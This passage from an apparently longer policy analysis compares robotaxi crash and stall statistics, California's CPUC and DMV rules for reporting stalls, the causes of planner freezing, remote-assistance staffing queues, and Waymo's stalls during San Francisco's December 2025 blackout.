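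*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares a national sample of police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2024 with federal reports on driverless cars from every company that files them. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the driverless car was stationary at impact 65 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for human-driven vehicles. In crashes where one vehicle turned into another's path, the figures were 42 and 5 percent. But in rear-end crashes, driverless cars were stationary slightly less often than human-driven ones.

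These figures have two possible explanations. A driverless car may have detected the other vehicle coming and stopped in time to soften the impact, which is good driving, or it may have been stopped where no driver would expect it. The reports don't show which happened.

A common way to judge drivers without mileage data is to divide the number of times they hit others by the number of times others hit them. For more serious rear-end crashes, Jang put this ratio at 0.12 for driverless cars and 1 for human drivers. The method assumes that how often others hit a car depends only on how much it drives. Suppose a fleet hits others 6 times and others hit it 50 times, a ratio of 0.12. If the cars began braking for no reason and others hit them 100 times instead, the ratio would fall to 0.06 and the fleet would look twice as careful.

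Jang found no sign of this bias, because driverless cars weren't stationary unusually often in rear-end crashes. This is only partly reassuring, since a car that brakes sharply may still be rolling when the car behind hits it.

The companies also write the narratives. Jang had a language model read them and decide which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded position of the damage indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model agreed in only 7, although it was told to rely on where the vehicles had touched. Teoh and colleagues also used these narratives when they judged that Waymo was definitely or possibly the main contributor to 10 of its 64 crashes, and Understanding AI used them for the 78 crashes it reviewed. Human readers may be harder to sway than a model, but they had little other evidence.

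Crash data can also make a stopped car look worse. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did, probably because companies tow any automated car that can't resume driving, however light the damage. A bump that a human driver would drive away from can become a five-day report because the robotaxi stalled afterward.

### The case for crash figures

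Despite these gaps, regulators have good reason to judge robotaxis mainly by their crashes. Police across the country record human crashes, so a regulator can compare a fleet with the drivers it replaces. Nobody keeps a similar record of how often people block a lane by double-parking or breaking down. A city that learned of 50 robotaxi stalls in a month couldn't tell whether human drivers would have blocked lanes more or less often over the same distance.

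Crashes also do the most serious harm. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes, and 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, than human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles. A regulator who got rid of stalls by making the cars drive more boldly could undo some of this large safety benefit.

Crashes are also hard to hide. They leave damage and often a police report, and under the federal order a company that fails to report one can be fined up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million. Counting stalls is harder because someone has to judge whether the car should have been moving.

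The three comparisons also agree in direction, though they aren't fully independent. Waymo and the Insurance Institute used the same federal reports, and Waymo collaborated on the Swiss Re study. Even so, the insurance claims came from people with a financial reason to blame Waymo.

Teoh and colleagues caution that a fleet with a lower crash rate than human drivers isn't necessarily safe, because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. They could test only Waymo, since other companies publish little or no mileage. According to Understanding AI, Tesla redacts nearly all useful information from its federal reports, including descriptions of what happened. The institute's researchers want companies to report mileage by month and location, but NHTSA has declined to add that requirement to the order. As a result, outsiders still can't calculate a reliable crash rate for most robotaxi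 companies.

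## Choosing what counts as a reportable stall

Regulators who want to count stalls, whether or not they cause a crash, need a rule for which stops to count. A robotaxi stops many times on every trip, and nearly all of these stops are ordinary driving, such as stopping for red lights, pedestrians and passengers. California has two rules for identifying the other stops, one from the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) and one from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV's 2026 rules left the CPUC's in place, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech, so robotaxi companies must follow both.

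### The first proposal and the dispute over it

In May 2023 the Commission's staff suggested using the minimal risk condition as the trigger for reporting. Under CPUC's *CPED Staff Proposal* (2023), companies would have filed a monthly report listing every time a car reached one. Each entry would have said where the car stopped, how it got moving again and how long help took to arrive. It would also have included a written account of what led to the stop, what risks it created and what the company had done to prevent another.

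Cruise, Waymo and a third developer, Zoox, wanted to report only stops that ended in a manual retrieval. They pointed out that the Department of Motor Vehicles requires cars to be able to reach a minimal risk condition, so reaching one doesn't necessarily indicate a problem. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, a trade group, argued that the data was irrelevant to safety. San Francisco's transport agencies thought reports of every call for remote assistance could be useful, even if many calls were harmless. They also wanted companies to report every unplanned stop their driverless cars had already made.

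The companies were right that a minimal risk condition is poor evidence of bad driving, as the broken driveshaft shows. But companies also have to report crashes in which someone hits their car from behind at a red light, and investigators work out afterward who was at fault. Investigators could treat stops the same way. The association's position is harder to defend, because three months earlier two private cars had collided while passing a disabled Cruise car.

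San Francisco prefers that a car's call for help trigger a report, but a call may last only a few seconds and delay nobody. A company could also lower its count by making its cars ask for help less often, even when asking would have shortened the stop.

The staff's trigger might also have missed some blocked lanes. California's rules at the time described a minimal risk condition as what a car resorts to when its driving system fails, or when a human driver ignores a request to take over. A car waiting for advice at a confusing construction site hasn't clearly failed, so a company could have left that wait out of its report while including a car that had pulled onto the shoulder.

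### The Commission's stoppage event

In CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* (2024), issued that November, the Commission adopted the staff proposal with changes and dropped the minimal risk condition as the trigger. It replaced it with the stoppage event, which has three tests:

1. A car operating under a Commission permit has come to a complete stop.
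2. It cannot proceed without outside assistance.
3. The stop lasts at least a set time.

Outside assistance includes advice from a remote assistant and help from someone at the scene. Waiting at a light, yielding and picking up passengers don't count as stops. But if a car stops for a red light and then gets stuck there, the event begins when it first stopped. The event ends when the car moves again, whether by itself or with a person driving.

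The set time is two minutes for individual reports and 30 seconds for fleet-wide figures. Companies file both every quarter. The Commission chose two minutes to catch the stops most likely to be disruptive or hazardous without making companies and staff process many minor ones.

The two-minute threshold applies on every kind of road, although a short stop on a freeway can be more dangerous than a long one on a quiet street. The crash on US 101 came 2 minutes and 18 seconds after the Waymo stopped, just past the threshold. If a car holds up a fire engine for 90 seconds and then moves with a remote assistant's advice, the stop does not get a separate report.

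That stop would still affect the fleet figures. These include the number of cars that someone drove or towed away, the number that staff restarted at the scene, the average time staff took to arrive, the average and median length of a stop, and the percentage of stops that ended in a removal. The Commission didn't list the total number of stops, but a reader can usually calculate it. If a company removed 40 cars, and 2 percent of its stops ended in a removal, it had about 2,000 stops.

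Companies continued to object before the final vote. Waymo wanted to count only stops with a passenger on board. The Commission refused, because an empty car might be on its way to someone who would then be stranded. The trade association and Zoox argued that the Commission was going beyond passenger safety, but the Commission disagreed. The association and Waymo also warned that data on routine driving could mislead the public. The Commission called this concern premature, since it hadn't yet decided what to publish.

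### The department's vehicle immobilization

The California Department of Motor Vehicles finished its rules in April 2026, and they count far fewer stops. The rules define a vehicle immobilization as a stop in an active travel lane by a driverless car that cannot continue driving and that someone has to retrieve or drive, either at the scene or remotely. There is no minimum duration. Companies testing driverless cars report immobilizations monthly, and companies in commercial service do so quarterly.

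This is close to what the companies had asked the Commission for in 2023. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV expanded the immobilization report partly because commenters wanted reports of minimal risk conditions merged into it. But if a car reaches a minimal risk condition and then drives on after remote advice, the stop doesn't fit the definition of an immobilization.

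The definition also treats companies differently according to how their remote staff work. If a car blocks a lane for four minutes, the stop counts if a remote driver then steers the car out, but not if a remote assistant suggests a path and the car drives itself out. Waymo relies on remote assistants, so a comparison of immobilizations could make it look better than a rival whose cars block lanes for just as long.

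San Francisco's transportation agency wrote to the department about a late draft of the rules, asking who decides whether a lane is "active" and whether the strip of pavement outside a fire station is active when no engine is using it (SFMTA, 2025). It also warned that a car could wait 10, 20 or 30 minutes for remote help without the company considering it unable to continue. The final rules kept the word "active" and set no limit on such waits.

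The department's reporting form adds to the confusion about whether a stop counts as an immobilization if a remote assistant gets the car moving again. Such a stop doesn't seem to be an immobilization, but the form's options for how a car left the lane include "moved by command issued by the remote assistant". Two companies could read the rule differently in good faith, and one would then report many more stalls than the other.

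### What each report records

| Information | 2023 staff proposal | Stoppage event of two minutes or more | Vehicle immobilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and coordinates | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for privately owned cars |
| Traffic lane | Whether the car blocked one | Whether the car blocked one | Only stops in a lane count |
| Transit | Whether it blocked a transit-only lane | Whether it blocked a transit lane, a stop or a vehicle's path | No |
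| Bike lane | Yes | Yes | No |
| Crosswalk or intersection | No | Yes | No |
| Emergency crews | Whether they became involved | Whether it blocked a fire station or a crew on its way, or stood inside an emergency scene | Whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or station, or interfered with a scene |
| Rail | Within 200 feet of a rail crossing | Within 7.5 feet of a track | On the tracks |
| Several cars at once | Only by comparing entries | Only by comparing entries | Yes, if the same company's cars were within 50 meters |
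| Passengers | How many, and how the ride ended | Whether one was aboard, and whether the ride was completed | No |
| Response to the stop | When remote or on-site help began, and when the car moved | When staff set out and arrived, if they went, and when the car moved | Minutes until a person drove the car |
| Cause | Written account | No | No |

For the stall on Mission Street, the Commission's rule would have required Cruise to report that its cars were blocking a bus lane. The department's rule would have required it to report that several cars had stopped together, but only if someone had to retrieve or drive them, and the form would not have recorded the bus. Neither report would have included the number of riders on the bus.

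Companies must use their own judgment to answer the emergency questions. SFMTA described a recent incident in which driverless cars came too close to an emergency scene, and the company then said the cars couldn't move because crews or equipment were too near. A company that sees the crews as the obstacle may not report that its cars interfered. SFMTA therefore wanted the department to check companies' reports against information from the emergency agencies, which would also reveal stops that companies had left out.

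SFMTA also reported that company staff had taken as long as 90 minutes to reach stopped cars, including when several cars were obstructing an emergency operation. The Commission's reports would show whether staff were sent late or had a long journey, while the department's reports combine the two. The department had also planned to make permit applicants state their response times and the number of people available to retrieve cars, but it dropped the idea after companies said these figures change with conditions.

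The lack of a stated cause is the most serious gap for anyone judging the claim about unequal blame. The Commission said it wanted to monitor why cars stop, but its list of required information doesn't include the reason. When a test driver takes over because the driving system has failed, the department requires the company to choose a cause from categories such as software, hardware, weather, construction and lost communication, and to describe what happened in plain language. The department requires none of this in the immobilization report when an empty driverless car blocks a street, though it can request more information about a particular incident.

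Neither report requires the software version. Without it, a regulator can't easily tell whether an update that reduced crashes also increased stalls.

### Four stops under each definition

Suppose a robotaxi in commercial service makes four unplanned stops in a month. The first blocks a lane for 90 seconds and the second for four minutes. Both end when a remote assistant gets the car moving. In the third, a fault leaves the car in a lane for 20 minutes until an employee drives it away. In the fourth, the car detects a fault, pulls into a parking space and waits 40 minutes for an employee.

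| Definition | 90 seconds in a lane, ended remotely | Four minutes in a lane, ended remotely | 20 minutes in a lane, retrieved | 40 minutes in a parking space, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stoppage event, fleet figures | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Stoppage event, individual report | No | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Vehicle immobilization | No | No | Counts | No |
| Every minimal risk condition | Unclear | Unclear | Counts | Counts |
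| Manual retrievals only | No | No | Counts | Counts |
| Every call for remote help | Counts | Counts | Counts if the car called | Counts if the car called |

The retrieval-only rule that the companies favored in 2023 would count the stall in the parking space, where the car was in nobody's way, but not the stall that blocked traffic for four minutes. The department's rule correctly excludes the parking space stall, but it also wrongly excludes the one that blocked traffic.

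Whether the second mistake matters depends on how common short stalls are. In the example, the car blocks lanes for 25.5 minutes in all, and one immobilization accounts for 20 of those minutes, or 78 percent. But suppose a fleet has 50 four-minute waits for every 20-minute retrieval. Immobilizations then account for only 20 of every 220 blocked minutes, or 9 percent. The department's reports can't show which case is more realistic, but the Commission's individual reports include both kinds of stop.

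The Commission's fleet figures have the opposite problem, because they include stops that block nobody. The four stops last 16.4 minutes on average, and the one in a parking space accounts for 40 of the 65.5 total minutes. If the company programmed its cars to find a parking space before stopping, the public would be much better off, but the average might not change. A regulator would have to read the individual reports to see the improvement.

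### Stops that end without help

Suppose the same car waits six minutes behind a delivery van, then drives around it when a gap opens. Because the car needed no outside help, this stop is neither a stoppage event nor an immobilization. It isn't reported, even though it delays the drivers behind the car longer than the four-minute stop, which is reported.

Because of this gap, the reports will tend to overrepresent software failures, the stalls that the rival explanation predicts. A car whose software can't find a path is more likely to need help than a car with too low a stopping threshold, which may wait until its estimate of the risk falls and then drive on. So if most reported stalls turn out to be software failures, that won't show that penalties have little effect on how readily cars stop. The reports will still include some stalls by overcautious cars, because some of those cars will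 call for help too.

Data from the first quarter of 2025 could show how large the gap is. From January to March, the Commission required companies already in commercial service to report every stop of two minutes or more, with or without assistance, to give them time to identify which stops needed help. The full definition applied from April. If a company reported 1,000 stops in the first quarter and 400 in the second, over the same mileage and in similar conditions, about 600 of the first 1,000 probably ended without help. Anyone who didn't know the definition had changed would think stalls had fallen by 60 percent.

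Complaints could also reveal some of the missing stalls. Companies used to give the Commission only quarterly totals. Since 2025 they have had to report each complaint with its time and place, and blocking a lane is one of the listed complaint types.

### Hard braking

A car that brakes hard for no good reason may stop for only a few seconds or not at all, so the incident won't appear in the stall reports. The California DMV requires separate reports of hard braking, but only from companies with testing permits, as the California State Assembly notes. The DMV's rules for commercial service contain no such requirement.

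Test fleets must report braking that exceeds 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second and cuts the car's speed by at least 3 meters per second, or about 7 mph. Each report gives the type of object that made the car brake, and one option is "no recognized object". That answer would be good evidence of needless braking, but the largest fleets don't have to provide it for their commercial driving.

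The requirement also applies only to roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. The department reasoned that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads, and that reports of harmless braking could mislead the public. SFMTA had objected that San Francisco has almost no such roads apart from freeways, so the city would probably produce no braking reports. It wanted the department to at least include braking for pedestrians and cyclists, who are mostly on slower streets.

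### Who gets to see the reports

The Commission posts quarterly reports on its website, but companies can claim that parts of them are confidential. Before the 2024 decision, Cruise and Waymo had claimed this for some of their data on trips, incidents and complaints. San Francisco wanted the Commission to decide in advance which information would be public, and argued that license plates and the precise locations of incidents should be. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance agreed, arguing that driverless cars have no driver whose privacy needs protecting. Cruise and Zoox preferred the existing procedure, in which a company makes a claim and the Commission evaluates it.

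The Commission kept that procedure and postponed settling the dispute. It said it would wait for a complete claim, based on trade secrets, privacy or both, that covered all the new kinds of data. The department's rules also protect trade secrets and other information exempt from California's public records law.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because exact trip records could reveal where a passenger lives. The time and place of a blocked lane are less sensitive, because other people on the street could see the car. Without those details, outsiders can't match a company's report to a 9-1-1 call, tell whether several cars stopped together or find out which bus was behind them. Cruise's redactions caused San Francisco the same kind of difficulty in 2023.

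As with crashes, outsiders also need mileage to compare fleets. The department collects each car's statewide mileage but didn't adopt SFMTA's request for separate totals by county and large city, so its reports can't be used to calculate immobilizations per mile for San Francisco alone. The Commission's trip reports include mileage and census tracts, so its staff could calculate a local rate for stoppage events during passenger service.

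Regulators may not learn from each other's data. The first stoppage reports were due at the Commission on May 1, 2025, and the Commission had said it might share them with the department. Yet according to the background paper for the State Assembly's June 2026 review of the new rules, the department had known of immobilizations only through social media and news reports.

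## How driving software and remote help end in a stop

California's stall reports don't record causes, so a regulator can't use them to tell whether a car stopped because its developer made it too cautious or because its software found no way forward. To work that out, the regulator needs to know something about what the software and the remote staff do before and during a stop.

### When every path looks unsafe

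A car's planner, the part of the software that picks a path, relies on predictions of where other road users will be over the next few seconds. These predictions get less precise the further ahead they reach. If a pedestrian's speed could be 0.5 meters per second above or below the software's estimate, then one second from now the pedestrian could be anywhere in a stretch 1 meter long. After four seconds the stretch is 4 meters long, which is more than the width of a traffic lane. With enough pedestrians around, these stretches cover the whole street, so every path ahead crosses one.

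*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem. When the surroundings are crowded enough, the planner rejects every path forward, and the robot stands still or makes needless detours even though a usable path usually exists.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that perfectly predicting where everyone will walk wouldn't solve the problem. Each person's path would still take up room, so the robot's best remaining path gets worse as more people arrive. The problem can arise in a sparse crowd too. When a few people walk toward the robot shoulder to shoulder, it finds no gap and goes around them all, although they would have let it through. In one cafeteria trial, a robot that did not expect people to make way swung so wide that it hit a wall.

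People get through crowds because they expect each other to adjust. Trautman's planner copies this by treating the robot as one more walker and predicting everyone's paths together. It starts with a separate prediction for each walker and combines them into possible futures, each containing one path per walker. It then multiplies the probability of each future by a factor for every pair of walkers at every moment:

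1 − α × exp(−d²/(2h²)),

where d is the distance between the two walkers, h sets how much room people keep, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily the planner penalizes close approaches. With α at 0.99, a future in which two walkers collide (d = 0) keeps at most 1 percent of its original weight, while one in which everybody stays well apart keeps nearly all of it. The futures that remain likely are the ones in which people make room, and the robot follows its own path in the likeliest of them.

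Trautman rejected the simpler method of assuming that everyone will get out of the robot's way, because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. In the joint method, if a person keeps coming, the new observations outweigh the expectation of cooperation, and the robot goes around the person.

Trautman tested the method over 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall, comparing several planners. At close to one person per square meter, the best version of the joint planner did about as well as a human steering the robot remotely. A planner that predicted each person separately, and was prone to freezing, behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Preventing freezing therefore didn't require accepting more risk. A frozen robot reaches the stopping threshold because its estimate of the chance of a crash is too high, since the estimate leaves out other people's efforts to avoid one.

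Planners that model this kind of cooperation were common in research by 2017, according to *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory* (Trautman and Patel, 2020). *Frozone* (2020) instead aims to reduce freezing in moderately dense crowds without assuming that anyone will cooperate. The robot in *L2B* (2020) can address the people around it to clear a path. Waymo (2023) added a similar audio alert to its cars, which tells pedestrians when they are standing in the car's planned path. The company also said that its software now resolved, without help, the vast majority of situations that stopped its cars or would once have stopped them.

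A planner can overestimate as well as underestimate how much people will cooperate. Trautman and Patel tested a learned planner that had caused no collisions in an earlier simulation study, and found it unsafe in 17 percent of runs based on recordings of real pedestrians. They attributed the difference to simulated people who gave way too easily. If a small robot wrongly predicts that a diner will step aside, someone may drop a tray, but a car that makes the same mistake could kill someone. A car's developer therefore has good reason to assume less cooperation, which will cause some extra stops.

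### A safety rule built on blame

The planner also needs a rule for what counts as safe. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the driving technology company Mobileye, proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The rule turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas that a computer can check.

One formula gives the distance a car must keep from the car in front. It assumes that the car in front brakes hard without warning, while the car behind speeds up until it responds and then brakes more gently. The minimum safe distance is

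v₁t + ½At² + (v₁ + At)²/(2B₁) − v₂²/(2B₂),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind, v₂ the speed of the car in front, t the response time and A the most the rear car might accelerate during that time. B₁ is the least braking that the rear car will then apply, and B₂ is the hardest braking that it expects from the car in front.

Suppose two cars are traveling at 10 meters per second (about 22 mph), with illustrative values of 0.5 seconds for t and 2, 4 and 8 meters per second squared for A, B₁ and B₂. The rear car covers 5.25 meters before it responds and another 15.1 meters while braking. The front car covers 6.25 meters while braking, so the safe distance is about 14.1 meters. If the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, it would need 20.4 meters. Other drivers would keep merging into a gap that long, and the car would have to drop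 back each time.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognize that choosing these values means trading safety against traffic flow, and they want regulators to help set them. Until regulators do, a developer that adopts the formula can make its cars drive more or less cautiously by changing a few numbers.

A stopped car is not allowed to start while the distance is too short, but with the same values it needs only 38 centimeters between it and another stopped car. This formula can make a car slow and hesitant, but it is unlikely to strand one in a line of traffic.

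Stalls are more likely where somebody has to yield, because another rule is that right of way is "given, not taken". A car that waited at a busy junction for every other driver to give way could wait a long time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for this in their model by letting a car without priority join the main road as long as the approaching car can still stop in time.

The model aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash and that it makes up for other people's reasonable mistakes where it can. It can't keep the car out of every crash. A car in the middle lane of a full highway can't escape if the car beside it swerves into it, and it could rule out that risk only by staying parked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat usefulness as a separate requirement. A car that changed lanes only when nobody else would have to adjust would be blameless but would block traffic, so they reject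 that reading of the duty of care. *Vision Zero* (2019), which builds on the model, also warns against overly defensive driving.

When used to judge a particular car's conduct, though, the model does ignore the harm from a blameless stop. The car in front may brake for any reason, but no harder than B₂, and a driver who then hits it from behind is responsible. The stopped car could stay in the lane for an hour without violating any of the formulas. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates the model into formal logic, interprets it as requiring cars to avoid aggressive driving but only permitting them to drive assertively. On that reading, a car that never drives assertively has done nothing wrong. Under the model, the Honda that changed lanes would probably be to blame for the crash on US 101, not the Waymo that had stopped.

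Adding a duty to keep moving would be difficult. On an ordinary road, each nearby vehicle puts an upper limit on how much the car may accelerate, and the car obeys all the limits by obeying the lowest. This makes the model easy to check even in heavy traffic, but an extra limit can only slow the car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring a car to accelerate when another vehicle approaches fast from behind, but pointed out that this could conflict with the need to brake for the car ahead. A duty to clear the lane could cause the same conflict.

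Developers can still have the software weigh the harm of stopping when it chooses among the maneuvers that the safety rule permits. A car could then prefer edging around a van to waiting behind it, and prefer it more strongly when a bus is waiting too. But if the rule excludes every way past the van, giving delay more weight won't get the car moving.

### Asking for help

Driving software can request help from a person when it has low confidence in its reading of a scene. In a simple version, the software calculates its confidence, for example 96 percent that a lane is closed, and sends a request if that figure is below a threshold the developer chooses. With a threshold of 95 percent, the car in this example would carry on, and with a threshold of 99 percent it would request help.

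Companies differ in what triggers a request for remote help, and a request is weak evidence that the car was stuck. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote help. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, gave an unusual road closure as an example of when a truck would request it. At May Mobility, staff suggest or approve maneuvers that may take the car outside its pre-approved behavior, so a request may reflect a limit the company set rather than a situation the software couldn't interpret. Waymo told Markey that its cars request help whenever more context might be useful, even if they could confidently proceed, and that they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anybody answers.

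None of the seven companies disclosed how often their staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, but Motional, a robotaxi developer, gave a breakdown by cause. About 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 helped cars around unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6 percent in early 2026. Motional attributes the drop to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. If its cars needed other kinds of help as often per mile as before, requests about obstacles fell by more than 99 percent. If the other kinds became more common, the fall was smaller. Either way, engineers seem to have greatly reduced requests about obstacles by improving the planner.

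A car waiting for remote help can block traffic in four directions if it stops in an intersection, but may inconvenience only its passenger if it pulls into a parking space. Motional's cars typically ask for help after a controlled stop or at very low speed. Waymo's software keeps making its own driving decisions while it waits for a reply. Aurora designs its trucks to make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody replies.

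### When requests outrun the staff

A power outage or a large street event can make many cars ask for remote help at once. Suppose a fleet sends 60 requests a minute that need an answer, and the staff can answer 50. The queue grows by 10 a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting. The next car to ask waits six minutes while the staff answer those 300. If requests then fall to 40 a minute, clearing the queue takes another half hour. Over the whole hour, the cars wait a combined 150 hours.

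Yet the company was only slightly short of staff. If each request takes 30 seconds, 25 people can answer 50 a minute. Five more people would have prevented the queue, and so would lowering the required confidence enough to cut requests by a fifth, from 60 to 48 a minute. Bigger surges are harder to cover. If 3,000 cars each asked for help every ten minutes, the company would need 150 people, about twice as many as Waymo had on duty in February 2026.

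The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Smith points out that stopped robotaxis can block each other, so staff may need to free particular cars first. If the car at the front of a blocked street is 200th in the queue, the cars behind it can't move even after staff answer their requests, and they may have to send new ones. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause delays that keep growing and last longer than the shortage of staff alone would explain.

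Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are. When staff are overloaded, it can bring in more people, move requests to another center or make fewer robotaxis available. Making fewer robotaxis available reduces the company's fare revenue, so it has a reason to delay that step if other people bear most of the harm from a queue of requests.

Markey's office paid more attention to transmission delay, which is 250 milliseconds each way for Waymo's overseas staff and 150 for its US staff. The extra 100 milliseconds could matter for steering a car remotely, but it adds almost nothing to a six-minute wait.

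Companies could also shorten stalls by giving remote staff more control. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a stuck car at up to 10 mph as a last resort, so that the car doesn't have to wait for someone to retrieve it. Waymo has a more limited tool that moves a stopped car off a high-speed road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

But human help can be wrong. According to Markey's office, a federal investigation found that a Waymo illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Pressing staff to clear the queue faster might lead to more errors like this.

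### Stops that follow a fallback rule

Some stops happen because the company decided in advance that certain events should end the trip. Waymo's cars, for example, pull over when they detect a collision, whether or not a person has confirmed it. Some faults, such as a broken driveshaft, force the car to stop. If the car can still drive after a fault, such as the loss of one of several overlapping sensors, the company has to decide whether the car should stop at once, finish the trip or drive slowly to a parking space.

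Cars may also stop when they lose the connection to remote staff. Waymo told Markey that its cars can keep driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over. Motional's cars move to a safe position or stay in one, and come to a controlled stop. Motional says the cars could operate safely with degraded communications, but it stops them out of caution and to keep track of the fleet. Markey's office sees such stops as a sign that the cars depend on timely human help. Both could be right, because a car on a quiet street can manage without a connection, but one that was already waiting for advice at a confusing construction site may be unable to continue.

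These fallbacks handle lost connections better than they handle slow answers. Waymo's letter describes pulling over when the car can't maintain a stable link, but a car 300th in the queue for remote help may still have a stable link. A developer could add a time limit, so that a car that has waited 30 seconds in a lane looks for a better place to wait. That would help only if the software could find a safe way out of the lane.

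A car can also stop because it has reached the edge of the area where it is allowed to drive. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2024) attached a map of the area where the state allowed it to operate. The road just outside such a boundary may be no harder to drive than the road inside it. Near the edge, a missed turn can leave a car on a ramp with nowhere legal to go, as may have happened in Miami. A company can avoid this by planning routes that stay well clear of the edge. Letting a car that has missed its turn continue to the nearest parking space might require the regulator's permission.

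### What a company can change by policy

| Why the car stops | What the company can change by policy | What needs better perception or planning |
|---|---|---|
| The planner rejects every path | How much clearance and certainty it requires | Predicting how other people will make room |
| The safety rule forbids moving | The response times and braking it assumes | Seeing around obstructions and judging who will yield |
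| The car is waiting for advice | Required confidence, staffing, order of the queue, where the car waits | Understanding the scene without help |
| The connection fails | Whether the car must stop, and how soon | Finishing the trip or reaching a good stopping place alone |
| Something on the car fails | Which faults end a trip at once | Driving safely with the parts that still work |
| The car reaches the edge of its area | How close to the edge it plans routes | Avoiding routing errors, and driving safely beyond the edge |

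A single fix can involve both columns. After the San Francisco power outage in December 2025, Waymo said that its rules for when cars seek confirmation dated from its early deployment and that it was adapting them to its current scale, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). That is a policy change the company could have made before the outage. But in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo also announced an update that gives cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross intersections with dark signals more decisively. With that information, a car can move sooner without taking more risk.

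A company can quickly lower the confidence its cars need to proceed, for example from 99 to 95 percent. The cars will then stall less often with little added risk if their confidence is accurate, but they will crash more if they are often wrong when they report 95 percent. A high threshold may therefore be a sensible response to poor perception, and an outsider who saw only the threshold could mistake it for excessive fear of blame.

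A regulator could test whether the software's setting is too cautious by asking the company to rerun its recorded stalls in simulation with a less cautious one. If many of the stalls disappear and no collisions or near misses replace them, the original setting was probably too cautious. If collisions appear, the company needs to improve the software before changing the setting. The simulated pedestrians and drivers would have to be as unwilling to yield as real ones, or the test would make the less cautious setting look safer than it is.

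## Sorting real stalls by cause

When a robotaxi stalls, the company may have told it to wait when it could have gone (chosen caution). The software may have misread the scene or found no way through (weak perception or planning). Or the staff, communications or charging that the car depends on may have been inadequate (failed operations). Only chosen caution fits the claim that unequal blame leads companies to set the stopping threshold too low. A regulator can use four questions to tell these causes apart.

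### How to diagnose a stall

| Question | If yes | If no | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the car have proceeded? | Any of the three causes is possible | The car lacked power, a working part or a way through, so ask how it got there | Video, sensor logs, and whether other vehicles got past |
| Did a person approve the move at once? | Chosen caution | Weak perception or planning, if the person had to correct the car | When the car asked, when someone opened the request, and what they answered |
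| Did a policy change cure the stalls without new sensing? | Chosen caution or failed operations | Weak perception or planning | Stalls and crashes per mile before and after, with the date of each change |
| Did stalls become more or less common when penalties changed? | Incentives probably affect them | No sign that incentives matter | Stalls per mile around the change, here and in a comparison city |

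These questions apply to one stall at a time, because a single event can include stalls with different causes. Other traffic often shows whether a car could have kept going. If ten drivers get past a robotaxi while it waits, there is probably a way through, though some of them may be taking a risk that the robotaxi shouldn't take.

To find out whether a person approved the move at once, the regulator has to separate the time the request waited to be opened from the time the assistant spent deciding. Suppose a car stands at an intersection for 6 minutes and 10 seconds because nobody opens its request for 6 minutes and an assistant then takes 10 seconds to approve it. The car wouldn't have waited at all if the company hadn't required approval, and it would have waited only 10 seconds if the company had employed enough staff. The regulator should therefore record both the approval requirement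 and the staff shortage as causes.

Asking an assistant can be worthwhile even if almost every request is quickly approved, because the benefit comes only from refusals. In the earlier example, a crash did $200,000 of harm, a stall $200 and a short pause $5. Suppose assistants approve 99 of every 100 requests, all of them safe, and the hundredth time they keep the car from taking a 1 in 50 chance of a crash. That refusal avoids an expected $4,000 of crash harm and causes a $200 stall, so checking is worth about $38 per request before counting the harm of waiting. Asking therefore makes sense if the answer comes within seconds and the pause does $5 of harm, but not if the car waits for minutes and does $200 of harm. The same rule can be right at noon and wrong by evening if assistants take longer to answer.

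If stalls fall after a policy change, such as a lower confidence threshold or more remote staff, without a rise in crashes or near misses, the cars' perception was already good enough. Suspending service doesn't help identify the cause, because it ends stalls of every kind.

Only the question about penalties bears on motive. The others can show that a company chose caution, but not why.

### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

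On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Insurance Journal reported that Waymos stood at intersections with their hazard lights on. The California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how many cars had stopped, for how long and why. Waymo (2026) replied in January that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

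Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes they also ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may cross, and wait for an answer. According to Waymo, this caused no notable problems for the first five hours. Waymo started recalling cars at about 3 pm, but only because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed down. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended rides and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot.

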